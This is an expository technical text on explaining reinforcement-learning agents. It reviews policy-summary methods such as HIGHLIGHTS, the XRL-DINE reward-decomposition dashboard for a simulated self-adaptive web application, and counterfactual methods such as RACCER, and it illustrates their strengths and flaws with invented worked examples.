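To find out what people learn from each element, Sequeira and Gervasio turned the selected moments into short videos of the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach a lilypad. They trained three agents. The "optimized" agent reached level 4.6 on average. The "high-vision" agent could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious. It often ran out of moves and averaged level 2.0. The "fear-water" agent lost 10,000 points whenever it died in the river, twice what it could gain at a lilypad, and never got past level 1.

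The study recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77, excluding those who failed a quiz on the rules or rushed. There were eleven kinds of summary, most made of four clips of about five seconds each. Every participant saw six kinds, each with videos of all three agents side by side. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think the agents were human. Participants then judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

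The table compares how people judged the three agents relative to each other with the agents' actual results. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Clips in the summary | Error about reaching advanced levels | Error about needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states only | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states only | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
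| Maxima only | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of the six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One path from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers of the frequent states judged relative ability perfectly and the need for help very badly, and viewers of the infrequent states did the reverse. Showing both kinds of state reduced the two large errors to 0.06 and raised the small ones only slightly. Pairing minima with maxima also worked well. These balanced selections let people see an agent's limits as well as its strengths. Viewers who saw one clip of each type judged poorly and reported the lowest confidence, perhaps because the mixture confused them. Viewers who saw only one clip, of a path from a minimum to a maximum, did much better.

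These numbers are only suggestive. About 42 people judged each kind of summary, and the significance tests show that the selection changed people's answers, but not which selection made those answers more accurate. The benchmark for "needs practice" is also questionable because it counts deaths in each region of the game but leaves out lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so anyone who correctly said that it needed practice there would have counted as wrong.

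### Scoring a decision by what is at stake

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses a single score for the importance of a state, the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A large gap means that a wrong action could greatly reduce future reward. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the highest-scoring states, along with some states before and after each one for context. In the original experiments, it ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 states each. The clips were meant to give people an overview of the agent's behaviour, but the same score can also identify which decisions an engineer should see explained with a reward chart.

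A variant measures the gap between the best and the second-best action. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the original score for a driving simulation and the variant for Pac-Man. The two scores can give completely different results. Here is the state of the invented application from the previous section, now called "afternoon", next to a new state.

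| Invented state | No Adaptation | Add Server | Remove Server | Best minus worst | Best minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 17.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Night | 14.0 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

If only one decision can be explained, the original rule selects the afternoon and the variant selects the night. In the afternoon, removing a server would be a clear mistake, but adding one would make almost no difference to the total. At night, both alternatives are clearly worse than doing nothing. So the original rule selects decisions where some action would be a clear mistake, while the variant selects decisions where one action is clearly best.

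Amir and Amir point out a weakness in their original score. When there are many actions, the agent may never seriously consider the worst one. Suppose the developers give the application a fourth action, shutting down every server, with a value of 3.0 in the afternoon. The gap rises from 2.0 to 14.0, although the actual choice has not changed. The variant avoids this problem but discards close decisions, which may be the ones an engineer most needs to examine. In the afternoon, a revenue loss of 1.0 almost cancelled out the gains in satisfaction and costs. Neither score reflects such a conflict, because both use only the totals.

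The most important states may also all look alike. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the version that removes near-duplicates, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A less important state can therefore stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important. For the web application, this would stop one long traffic surge from filling the whole summary.

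Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV by asking people to choose the better of two Pac-Man agents, with a small bonus for each correct choice. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. In the first experiment, with 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 participants, the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but did not differ significantly in the other two comparisons.

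Clips from the start of play misled viewers most in the comparison that should have been easiest. The best agent took more risks early in the game, and viewers thought it was about to lose. An engineer who reads a log from the top until time runs out selects decisions in much the same way.

### What a selection leaves out

Both scores can miss small errors that happen often. Suppose the invented application runs one server too many all night, at a true loss of 0.05 per decision. None of these decisions would be selected for explanation, but over ten hours 600 of them would add up to a loss of 30, fifteen times the 2.0 at stake in the afternoon.

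Some researchers deliberately leave such errors out of explanations. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, study people who can temporarily take over from an agent but incur a penalty for doing so. They give the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. Even if this happens often, it barely affects safety or travel time, so a driver deciding when to take over doesn't need to know about it. Leaving the error out makes sense for a driver, but the owner of a web application does need to know about the unneeded server, because they pay for every minute it runs.

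A more basic problem is that the scores use the agent's own estimates. If the application has tried adding servers too rarely and undervalues this action, its estimate of what is at stake when it decides not to add one will also be wrong. Amir and Amir warn that weak agents may not recognise states that people would consider important. The selection is therefore least reliable for poorly trained policies, which engineers most need to inspect.

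All these methods select from recorded or simulated behaviour, so they miss states that the system has never visited. If a web application has never been through a major sale, for example, its record contains no decisions made during one. The infrequent states in Sequeira and Gervasio's framework at least indicate where the agent has little experience, and the framework also measures how much of the range of possible observations the agent has seen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* describes a possible remedy by Rupprecht and colleagues, who use a generative model to produce states according to a user-defined objective. An engineer could use something similar to test the policy on extreme traffic, provided the generated states are realistic.

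A list of real and important decisions can still misrepresent the agent's overall behaviour. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) propose a method designed to show the agent at its best. They collect runs from throughout training and score every step by the gap between the best and worst action, multiplied by a measure of closeness to the goal. From the runs with the highest average scores, they take the one with the best outcome. In Lunar Lander, the top five runs had an average reward of 207. The top five under the plain gap averaged 117, and all of them lasted until the time limit of 1,000 steps. Clifford and colleagues consider this a failure of the plain gap because they want to show optimal behaviour, but an operator deciding whether to trust the agent might learn more from those long, aimless flights.

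They then force a different action at each step of the chosen run and report that every alternative earned less. They present this as an explanation of why the agent took that path. But a run chosen for its excellent result will beat most alternatives partly because of that selection, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agent usually chooses well.

The selected decisions can also alarm people. In a pilot study by Menkes and colleagues, viewers who saw a collision in the summary tended to match it with other scenes containing collisions, whatever the agent's speed or lane changes. A list of the web application's worst moments might similarly lead an operator to switch off a policy that fails only twice a year. Amir and Amir therefore recommend telling viewers how likely each state is. For the web application, a line such as "this situation arose 3 times in 10,000 decisions" would be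 enough.

Viewers' confidence is not a reliable sign of how good a summary is. In one of Amir and Amir's comparisons, people chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it omits.

### Choosing for a purpose

Much recent work starts from what the viewer has to decide. *I Don't Think So* (2021) had already pointed out that two agents may behave alike in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects, even if their overall ability differs greatly. Someone choosing between them needs to see where they disagree. For a self-adaptive system, the two agents could be the policy before and after a month of learning.

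To help people decide when to take over from an agent, Menkes and colleagues looked for the five episodes from which a simple model could best predict the agent's actions in other episodes. They reasoned that a person could then predict them too. The test agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated highway, but in the leftmost lane it could only accelerate or only brake. Participants saw pairs of situations and chose the one in which they would take over. Among 160 people, those who had seen a summary that scored high on this prediction measure chose better than those who had seen a low-scoring one (p = 0.02). This shows that the score measures something useful, but the study did not compare the method with HIGHLIGHTS or random clips. The score also counts every recorded decision equally, so common and unimportant behaviour weighs heavily in it, contrary to the paper's argument about the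 empty road. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) also chooses examples by what a viewer could infer from them, but uses Bayesian inference instead of entropy or value gaps.

Researchers who train agents also need to find critical states, but define them differently. *CARL* (2025) looks for states where the agent spreads its choices over several actions, on the grounds that a hard choice is often an important one. Unlike the gap between best and second-best, this rule would favour the web application's close decision in the afternoon. It could also select states where the choice doesn't matter because two actions are equally good.

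*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) defines critical states as those where changing the policy would bring the greatest gain. It finds them by measuring how much an improved policy's action probabilities differ from those of the current policy. In a task that involved picking up a key, the method identified the key and a state that was critical only because of flaws in the current policy. A language model that read through a run and named the critical state found only the key. Comparing policies is the most direct way to find a policy's errors, including errors that are not visible in its own action values. However, it requires a better policy, which the operator of a live system rarely has.

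Another response is to describe the behaviour in words instead of selecting clips. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, used a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour from text descriptions of 50 episodes in a simple grid world. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos for understanding the agent. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, their performance did not differ significantly between the two formats for any of the three agents.

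A text summary can cover far more behaviour than five clips, but the language model still selects which patterns to mention, and it can describe patterns that never occurred. When Admoni and colleagues asked experts to check the summaries, the average score for correctness was 0.82 out of 1. The experts found no support for one statement, that an agent "frequently checks for walls". Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did, but the language model had received only descriptions of observations, actions and rewards, not the agent's action values.

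## What do engineers see when the two methods are combined?

XRL-DINE, the technique that Feit and colleagues developed for self-adaptive systems, combines reward decomposition with interestingness elements. Reward decomposition compares actions using the policy's own estimates, but it doesn't identify which decisions to examine. Interestingness elements do, though without showing what the policy was trading off. XRL-DINE tracks each reward channel while the system runs, marks moments that meet set conditions, and shows the engineer how the available actions scored in each channel. The units it displays are called *decomposed interestingness elements*, or DINEs.

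Engineers could already search the history of a self-adaptive system. García-Domínguez and colleagues, for example, store past states in a graph that grows over time, but someone has to write a query to find the interesting part. Ullauri and colleagues later automated this selection for a system that uses reinforcement learning, mainly to keep the graph small, whereas Feit and colleagues wanted to reduce how much engineers have to examine.

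In the user study, Metzger and colleagues add that a DINE is information from which a person can work out the causes of a decision, but not yet an explanation. Of the three types, one compares the channels in a single state, one flags conflicts between channels, and one marks high and low points.

### Comparing the channels in one state

The "reward channel dominance" DINE shows the value of every action in every channel as a chart of stacked columns, one column per action. Its absolute version draws the channel values as they are. For the invented web application in its afternoon state, that gives columns of 17.0, 16.8 and 15.0, which look nearly the same height. The relative version therefore subtracts each channel's lowest value:

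D_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − min_b Q_c(s, b)

The lowest values in the example are 8.0 for satisfaction and 3.5 for revenue, both for Remove Server, and 2.5 for costs, for Add Server. Subtracting them leaves this:

| Invented relative values | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Adaptation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Add Server | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Remove Server | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

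Every value in a channel has dropped by the same amount, so the differences between actions are unchanged. No Adaptation is still 0.2 ahead of Add Server. But the values no longer show the channel's overall level, so a channel with heavy expected losses for every action looks the same as one with expected gains. The dashboard therefore shows both versions.

The word "dominance" can mislead, though, by suggesting that the largest channel decided the choice. Satisfaction makes up two thirds of No Adaptation's column, but that 2.0 is its advantage over Remove Server, which was never close to being chosen. Its satisfaction advantage over Add Server, the closest alternative, is only 0.7, less than its revenue disadvantage of 1.0. An extra action with a very low satisfaction value, such as shutting down every server, would also lengthen the satisfaction bars of all the others without changing the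 choice. Comparing the chosen action with its closest alternative, channel by channel, is safer. For systems with many actions and channels, Feit and colleagues suggest generating minimal sufficient explanations, which do this comparison automatically.

### Flagging a conflict

A second DINE selects moments to bring to the engineer's attention. It is based on execution certainty, which Sequeira and Gervasio compute from how often an agent takes each action in a state. Because those counts are not very informative once a policy has settled, Feit and colleagues apply its evenness formula to action values instead, separately for each channel.

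XRL-DINE flags a decision if, in at least one channel, the inequality among the action values is at least a threshold ρ and the highest-valued action differs from the one the whole system chose. In the afternoon state, the system chose No Adaptation. Add Server has the highest value in the revenue channel and Remove Server has the highest in the cost channel, so either channel can trigger a flag if its action values are unequal enough. The satisfaction channel can't, because its highest-valued action is No Adaptation.

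Whether revenue and costs pass the threshold depends on a detail that neither Feit and colleagues nor Metzger and colleagues spell out. The evenness formula needs shares that add up to 1, while action values can be any size and can be negative. One could subtract the lowest value in the channel and divide by the sum of what remains. One could also use softmax, a standard formula that raises e to the power of each value and then divides by the sum. If inequality means 1 minus evenness, the two give quite different results:

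| Channel in the invented afternoon state | Inequality, lowest value subtracted | Inequality, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Revenue | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Costs | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The prototype's default for ρ is 0.3. At that threshold, XRL-DINE would flag the decision for both revenue and costs if it subtracted the lowest value, but would flag nothing if it used softmax. With three actions, subtracting the lowest value never gives an inequality below 0.37, so a threshold of 0.3 would filter out nothing. Before reusing a threshold in another system, an engineer should check whether the code subtracts the lowest value or applies softmax.

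For each flag, the version of XRL-DINE in the user study also writes a sentence from a fixed template, filling in the channel in conflict, that channel's best action, the action actually chosen, and the channel that dominated the choice. For the invented application, the sentence might read: "To reach the goal Revenue, I should actually choose action Add Server. However, it is currently more important to choose action No Adaptation to achieve the goal User Satisfaction." The template names only one dominant channel, but in this case satisfaction outweighed the lost revenue only when combined with costs, so the sentence may not be true.

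Metzger and colleagues assess their technique against four requirements that Miller drew from research on how people explain things to each other: explanations should be contrastive, selective, causal and conversational. They consider the first two met and the other two open. For instance, a reader can't ask the template a follow-up question. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (Metzger, Bartel and Laufer, 2023) therefore proposes a chatbot called Chat4XAI. The researchers' institute, paluno, describes it as a way for developers and users to understand a system's decisions through dialogue with a language model.

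### Marking the high and low points

The third DINE, "reward channel extremum", adapts the local minima and maxima of Sequeira and Gervasio. Since SWIM's states hardly ever repeat, XRL-DINE predicts the next states instead of looking them up in past data. In each time step it goes through the following procedure:

1. For every available action, predict the state that would follow.
2. For every channel, take the highest action value in the current state and in each predicted state. These are the channel's state values.
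3. Mark a minimum if the current state value lies at least φ below the lowest predicted one, and a maximum if it lies at least φ above the highest.

Suppose the invented application's revenue channel has a state value of 5.0, and its predicted values are 5.2 after No Adaptation, 5.6 after Add Server and 5.3 after Remove Server. The lowest prediction is 0.2 above the current value, so the dashboard would mark a revenue minimum at the prototype's default φ of 0.1 but not at a φ of 0.3.

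XRL-DINE can run the same check on the combined values and attach an ordinary reward decomposition chart when the system as a whole reaches a high or low point. An engineer can then see how quickly the policy gets out of a bad state and which channel does worse as a result.

φ is in the units of the reward, whereas ρ applies to normalised values. A developer who rescales the reward would therefore have to set φ again. For example, doubling every term of the reward formula would leave the best policy the same, but the differences between states would double and more of them would exceed φ. A single φ for all channels also picks up more extrema in channels with large swings than in those with small ones.

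### How the prototype works

The prototype learns with a Double Deep Q-Network, a common value-based method that uses one copy of its network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value. This reduces the overestimates that come from picking and valuing with the same noisy numbers. Feit and colleagues extended it to several channels with the update rule of their source for reward decomposition, Juozapaitis and colleagues. Together, the two ideas give each channel the target

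target_c = r_c + γ × Q′_c(s′, a*), where a* = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

Here Q′ is the second copy of the network, and a* is the action with the highest total across all channels in the next state.

This target determines what a flag means. Because a* comes from the total, a revenue value of 5.0 for Add Server is the revenue to expect if the system adds a server now and then continues under its usual mixed policy. The revenue channel's "own choice" is the action with the highest expected revenue if the system takes it now and then returns to that policy. A system trained only on revenue might choose differently, so Feit and colleagues' description of each channel as a sub-agent that decides for an action can be misleading.

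The network stores each event in a *replay memory* as a state, action, reward and next state, and learns from a random batch of stored events at every time step. XRL-DINE uses the same memory to train its environment model, a plain feed-forward network that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The learning algorithm also passes its action values to XRL-DINE at each step. The only change to the link between learner and application is that the application returns a list of rewards, one per channel, instead of a single number.

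Early in learning, the memory holds too little data for a good environment model. Metzger and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem because they want to explain the policy after it has settled, which takes tens of thousands of steps. By then the memory should hold enough data overall, but it may cover some actions poorly. A settled policy mostly repeats its greedy actions, while the extremum check needs a prediction for every action, including those the system hardly ever takes. Feit and colleagues do not report how accurate the model's predictions are.

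XRL-DINE requires access to action values. Policy-based learning methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't learn these values, so XRL-DINE can't explain their decisions.

The dashboard puts everything on one time axis, in five linked parts:

- a line graph of the state, with about a dozen measurements on a common scale
- the reward received in each channel, with minima and maxima marked
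- the sequence of actions the system took
- the flagged conflicts, each in the colour of its channel and labelled with that channel's best action
- the dominance charts for whichever time step the engineer selects

Pointing at one part highlights the same moment in the others. The whole history stays in view, so the engineer does not have to remember it.

### A reward for SWIM in three parts

Feit and colleagues tried the technique on SWIM, the simulated web application. The system had five actions: add or remove a server, raise or lower the dimmer, or do nothing. They split the reward as follows:

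R_total = 4 × R_satisfaction + 2 × R_revenue + 1 × R_costs

The satisfaction reward, R_satisfaction, depends on the average response time, x. It is 0.5 up to 0.02 seconds, falls in a straight line to −0.5 at 1 second, and then falls by only 0.05 for each further second. Cutting the response time by a tenth of a second raises the reward by about 0.1 between 0.02 and 1 second, but by only 0.005 above 1 second. The immediate incentive to speed up a badly overloaded site is therefore small unless the response time can drop below a second.

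The other two parts are

R_revenue = τ × request rate × (d × R_O + (1 − d) × R_M)

R_costs = −τ × price per server × number of servers

where τ is the length of a time step, d is the dimmer value, and R_O and R_M are the revenue from a request with and without optional content.

Feit and colleagues found the weights by experiment. They mainly wanted to keep any one channel from being so strong that the others had no influence on the choice of action. Their second criterion was to stay close to SWIM's original utility function. This order suits a demonstration of trade-offs, which needs more than one channel to influence the choice, but the owner of a real application can't set the weights that way. The weights alone also don't show how much each goal counts. A weight of 4 on a quantity that mostly lies between −0.5 and 0.5 may matter more or less than a weight of 2 on revenue, depending on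 traffic and prices.

The formula also includes two penalties. An illegal action brings a fixed penalty in each channel. Every action except No Adaptation also brings a penalty of 0.1, to account for the computing effort and discourage constant changes. The description of the scenario below implies that this second penalty also applies in all three channels. If so, part of what the chart labels "costs" or "user satisfaction" is actually the penalty for adapting. A fourth channel would have kept the penalties separate.

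### Fifteen steps of a traffic surge

The published example begins at time step 22,575, soon after the policy first settled. Feit and colleagues renumber this step as 1. The application is running ten servers with its dimmer at 0.1, so a tenth of requests receive optional content.

Requests peak briefly at step 2. By step 5 the policy has cut the number of servers by two, to eight. The request rate rises again between steps 4 and 6 and stays high. The policy lowers the dimmer at steps 4 and 6, so that it reaches 0 by step 7, and then makes no further changes until step 13. The satisfaction reward, which dipped when the policy removed the servers, recovers and levels off. Revenue settles lower, and the reward for costs is higher because there are fewer servers to pay for.

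The flags show what the policy gave up. From step 2 to step 13, the action with the highest revenue value is Add Server, and the system does not take it. In the second half of the example, the costs channel often has its highest value for Remove Server, the exact opposite. (Feit and colleagues connect this with a falling request rate, although they also describe the rate as staying high to the end.)

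The revenue flags look odd at first because the revenue formula contains neither the number of servers nor the response time, so a system optimizing only revenue would turn up the dimmer and ignore the servers. Feit and colleagues explain that extra servers would make room to raise the dimmer later without hurting satisfaction. This makes sense if the revenue values describe the mixed policy. If the system raised the dimmer under heavy load without adding a server, that policy would soon lower it again, whereas the benefit of a new server lasts longer. An engineer who assumed the flag came from an agent optimizing only revenue would misunderstand the reason for it.

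In the dominance chart for step 13, the last decision before the system adds a server, No Adaptation is just ahead of Add Server, and Remove Server has less than half of No Adaptation's relative total. Satisfaction contributes most to the No Adaptation column, but without the small contribution from costs, No Adaptation would not be ahead of Add Server. The invented afternoon state has the same pattern.

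The penalty for acting apparently counts in every channel, so some of the cost advantage that settled the decision may come from that penalty rather than from the price of a server. The chart doesn't show how much comes from each, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether the reward formula makes servers too expensive.

Feit and colleagues sum up the policy's strategy as lowering the dimmer, which protects satisfaction and costs at the expense of revenue. This describes the first six steps well. By step 7 the dimmer has reached its minimum of 0, so the main decision for the rest of the example is whether to pay for another server. They also point out that the delay before a new server helps may affect this comparison. The charts, which give one number per channel, do not show the delay. Metzger and colleagues suggest adding RUDDER, a method that assigns delayed rewards to the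 actions that caused them.

### From the chart to a new reward function

If the owner thinks the application gives up revenue too readily, any one of three changes would reverse the decision in the invented afternoon state. The owner could raise the weight of revenue by more than a fifth, as calculated earlier, cut the weight of costs to below 60% of its present level, or cut the weight of satisfaction to below about 71%. At 60% of the present cost weight, No Adaptation's advantages (0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) exactly equal its revenue disadvantage of 1.0.

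All three changes add the extra server here, but they would affect other decisions differently. A lower weight on costs also makes servers count as less expensive at three in the morning. A lower weight on satisfaction makes slow pages more acceptable in every decision. The chart doesn't show which change is right, but the engineer can use it to turn a vague complaint about lost revenue into a question the owner can answer, which is whether the formula makes servers too expensive or values speed too highly.

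The engineer should check the estimates before changing the weights. If No Adaptation's surprising lead in satisfaction comes from too few trials of Add Server, new weights would compensate for a bad estimate and then distort the system's choices once the estimate improved. Deliberately trying Add Server a few times under similar traffic would be a better remedy.

Feit and colleagues describe this use of the dashboard but do not report rewriting the reward, retraining the policy and checking whether it behaved as intended. The example shows that the charts reveal a trade-off that makes sense to someone who knows web applications, but not yet that engineers can use the charts to repair a reward function. As future work, Feit and colleagues propose that the tool itself suggest changes to the reward.

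### How many flags?

Feit and colleagues measured how much information an engineer would face by running the system on several recorded workloads for a total of 62,000 time steps. They filtered the results of this single run with different thresholds, so every setting applied to the same decisions. The share of flagged decisions ranged from nearly none to all, depending on ρ, and the number of minima and maxima fell as φ rose from 0 to 5. An engineer can change both thresholds while the system is running, and might keep them high for routine monitoring and lower them to track down a fault.

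The measurements show that the thresholds control the number of flags, but little else, since raising a threshold can only remove flags. Feit and colleagues use the counts as an indirect measure of mental effort and say that user studies should complement them. In the invented application, which makes 1,440 decisions a day, even a rate of 10% would leave 144 flags to read. Many of these might repeat each other, as they do in the published scenario, where the revenue channel points to the same action for twelve steps in a row. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS-DIV removes such near-duplicates, but XRL-DINE does not.

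### Errors that raise no flag

The dashboard flags a decision only if some channel's best action differs from the one the system took. When all channels have the same best action, the dashboard shows no conflict, even if that action is wrong.

This can easily happen because the channels learn from the same stored events and receive the same measurements. For example, traffic on the invented application might jump every morning at nine, but the time of day is not among its measurements. In the past, the application has mostly removed servers when traffic was about to fall, and this worked well. At ten to nine, with traffic still light, all three channels have their highest value for Remove Server. The application removes a server and is overloaded ten minutes later. XRL-DINE would not have flagged the decision, and the dominance chart would have shown all three channels in agreement. A broken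 sensor that reports too few requests could have the same effect.

The extremum DINE might mark a low point once the site has slowed down, but the mistake comes earlier and the mark does not point back to it. The infrequent states that Sequeira and Gervasio pick out would help more. Feit and colleagues even introduce interestingness elements with an example of this kind, an abrupt and unfamiliar rise in requests, but none of their three DINEs measures how familiar a state is. An engineer who relies on the dashboard would have to add such a measure, and should treat an unflagged stretch only as a period without conflict between the goals, since errors may still have occurred.

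### Important or uncertain?

Feit and colleagues called the conflict flag "Important Interaction" in 2022. Metzger and colleagues call it "Uncertain Action" in the preprint of the user study, which reports data from early 2023. The calculation appears to be the same. Both definitions require an action value that differs greatly from the values of the alternatives, apply ρ to each channel, and require that the channel's best action differ from the chosen one. They match almost word for word, except that "important" has become "uncertain".

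Sequeira and Gervasio call a situation uncertain when an agent spreads its choices evenly, and they note that earlier work used "importance" for large gaps between action values. "Importance" fits XRL-DINE's formula better, because XRL-DINE raises a flag when one action's value clearly stands out in a channel. Feit and colleagues renamed the original element because they recognised that their modification had changed its meaning.

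The argument for the measure in the user study makes the mismatch plainer. Metzger and colleagues object that counting actions would make a greedy choice look certain even when another action is worth almost as much. That is a good reason to look for *small* differences between the totals. Their measure looks for large differences within a channel, and the two can come apart:

| Invented decision | Lead over the next-best action | Channels with a different best action | Conflict flag? | Close decision? |
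|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon: change nothing | 0.2 | Revenue, costs | Yes | Yes |
| Severe overload: add a server | 8.0 | Costs | Yes | No |
| Quiet night, fewest servers allowed: change nothing | 0.1 | None | No | Yes |

During the overload, the policy clearly favors one action, but the dashboard would label the decision uncertain because removing a server would save money. At night, the actions are nearly tied, yet the decision gets no label. This assumes that the differences within the channels exceed ρ.

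Something similar happens in the published scenario. Metzger and colleagues describe the alternatives shown next to an uncertain action as ones the system might also have chosen. At step 13, Add Server and Remove Server are both flagged, but only Add Server was a realistic possibility. It came a close second, while Remove Server had less than half the relative total of the chosen action.

The name could also lead an engineer to the wrong remedy. Metzger and colleagues suggest that uncertain situations may call for more training or stronger rewards, which is sensible when a policy cannot tell two actions apart. But a flag may also mark a trade-off that the policy has learned well, such as paying for a server to keep the site fast, and further training would not remove it. A dashboard could avoid this confusion by marking conflicts between channels separately from small leads in the total,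 since XRL-DINE already has the numbers for both.

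## Can an operator ask what would have changed the decision?

XRL-DINE's charts compare the available actions in a situation that actually occurred. An operator can use them to see why the invented web application changed nothing in the afternoon instead of adding a server. But an operator who has just watched pages slow down may want to know how much heavier the traffic would have had to be for the application to add one. The charts don't show this, because all their numbers are for the conditions that occurred that afternoon.

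A *counterfactual explanation* tells the operator what would have changed the decision by showing a similar situation in which the policy would have acted differently. If the policy chose action a in state x, the explanation is another state x′ in which it chooses a different action a′. For the web application, it might read, "At 75 requests per second instead of 60, the application would have added a server." This gives the operator an idea of how small a change would have altered the decision and which measurements the policy reacts to. Counterfactuals can also expose faults. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) cites earlier work in which counterfactuals helped people recognise game-playing agents that relied on irrelevant pixels the researchers had planted in the image.

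The methods in EARL (Explanations using Alternative Realities for Reinforcement Learning), a Python library by Gajcin and colleagues, look for a changed situation in which the policy would pick another action. This is easy to confuse with comparing two actions in the same situation, as Gajcin and colleagues do in the example they use to introduce counterfactual explanation. They justify a walking robot's left turn by showing that it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight on.

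### Generating a state or searching for one

Counterfactual explanations are well established for classifiers. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. The usual method finds the smallest change in the input that changes the output. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where two states can have similar measurements and still be many actions apart. A state with the same traffic and number of servers but half the response time looks close to the web application's present state, yet the application may have no way to reach it.

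EARL includes one method that works from measurements alone and three variants of another that takes the route into account.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) introduced the first method, which treats the task as a kind of translation. It groups recorded states by the action the policy chooses in them, then trains two neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a state and a target action and produces an altered state. The discriminator learns to distinguish real states from generated ones, which pushes the generator to produce realistic states. After training, the generator can turn a "change nothing" state into an "add a server" state in a single pass. The original handled only images, so Gajcin and colleagues wrote a version for lists of measurements, which is what most self-adaptive systems record.

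RACCER, Gajcin and Dusparic's method, starts from the state in question and tries actions in a simulator until it finds a state where the policy would choose the desired action. An operator therefore sees both the alternative state and the steps that lead to it.

Neither method needs the reward channels, so both can explain policies that XRL-DINE can't, including those that learn action probabilities directly. But a counterfactual contains no information about what the policy was trading off.

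### How RACCER ranks the alternatives

RACCER scores every sequence of actions A that leads from x to a candidate state. It combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

- R, *reachability*, is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to the range from 0 to 1.
- F, *fidelity*, is 1 minus the probability that the policy would take those actions.
- S, *stochastic uncertainty*, is 1 minus the share of simulated runs of the sequence that end with the policy choosing a′.

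The overall score is a weighted sum:

L = αR + βF + γS

Gajcin and Dusparic explain the need for F with the example of an agent that must pick up a red or a blue key before opening a door. The statement "it would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue key. F is narrower than the overall fidelity of an explanation. It measures whether the route to the alternative is typical of the policy, and an alternative can pass this test without showing why the policy made its original choice.

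The original version of RACCER finds its candidates with a tree search. The current state is the root, and each branch is an action. In every round the algorithm picks a promising or little-explored state, simulates all the actions available there, scores the results and updates the scores further up the tree. After 300 rounds it discards every state in which the policy would not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest score.

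An invented example shows a weakness in this score. In the afternoon state, the action values are 17.0 for No Adaptation, 16.8 for Add Server and 15.0 for Remove Server. The operator asks when the application would have added a server, and the search finds two candidates. For simplicity, the action values stay the same for both steps of the first candidate, R is the number of actions divided by 20, and all three weights are 1.

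| Invented candidate | Runs that end with Add Server | R | F | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing twice while traffic grows | 8 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Remove a server | 10 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The second candidate wins, so the operator would learn that the application would have added a server if it had just removed one. This is true but useless, and a greedy policy would never remove a server in this state.

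The problem arises because RACCER's published formula estimates probabilities by applying softmax to the action values. This gives No Adaptation a probability of only 51%, although a greedy policy always chooses it. With the greedy policy's actual probabilities, F would be 0 for the first candidate and 1 for the second, and the first would win easily, with 0.30 against 1.05. A developer who uses RACCER with a greedy policy should therefore replace the softmax estimate or give F a larger weight. If a policy outputs action probabilities, those can be used directly.

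### Looking ahead and looking back

The original RACCER uses a tree search that runs forward from the present state. RACCER-Advance, a faster variant, also searches forward but replaces the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of action sequences over many generations. RACCER-Rewind uses the same algorithm but starts several steps in the past and searches for other actions that would have led to a different decision now.

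For the invented web application, RACCER-Advance might generate the explanation "If the application makes no changes for two more minutes and traffic keeps growing, it will add a server." RACCER-Rewind might generate "If the application had not removed a server ten minutes ago, it would not be lowering its dimmer now." An operator deciding whether to intervene would probably prefer the forward-looking explanation, but the backward-looking one is more useful after an incident.

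All three variants change the situation by changing the system's own actions. Only the simulator changes the traffic, so the operator gets an answer to the original question about heavier traffic only if the simulated traffic happens to rise. Gajcin and Dusparic criticise GANterfactual-RL for altering things outside the agent's control. This objection is fair if the explanation is meant as advice about what to do next, but operators often want to ask about the request rate, which is also outside a web application's control.

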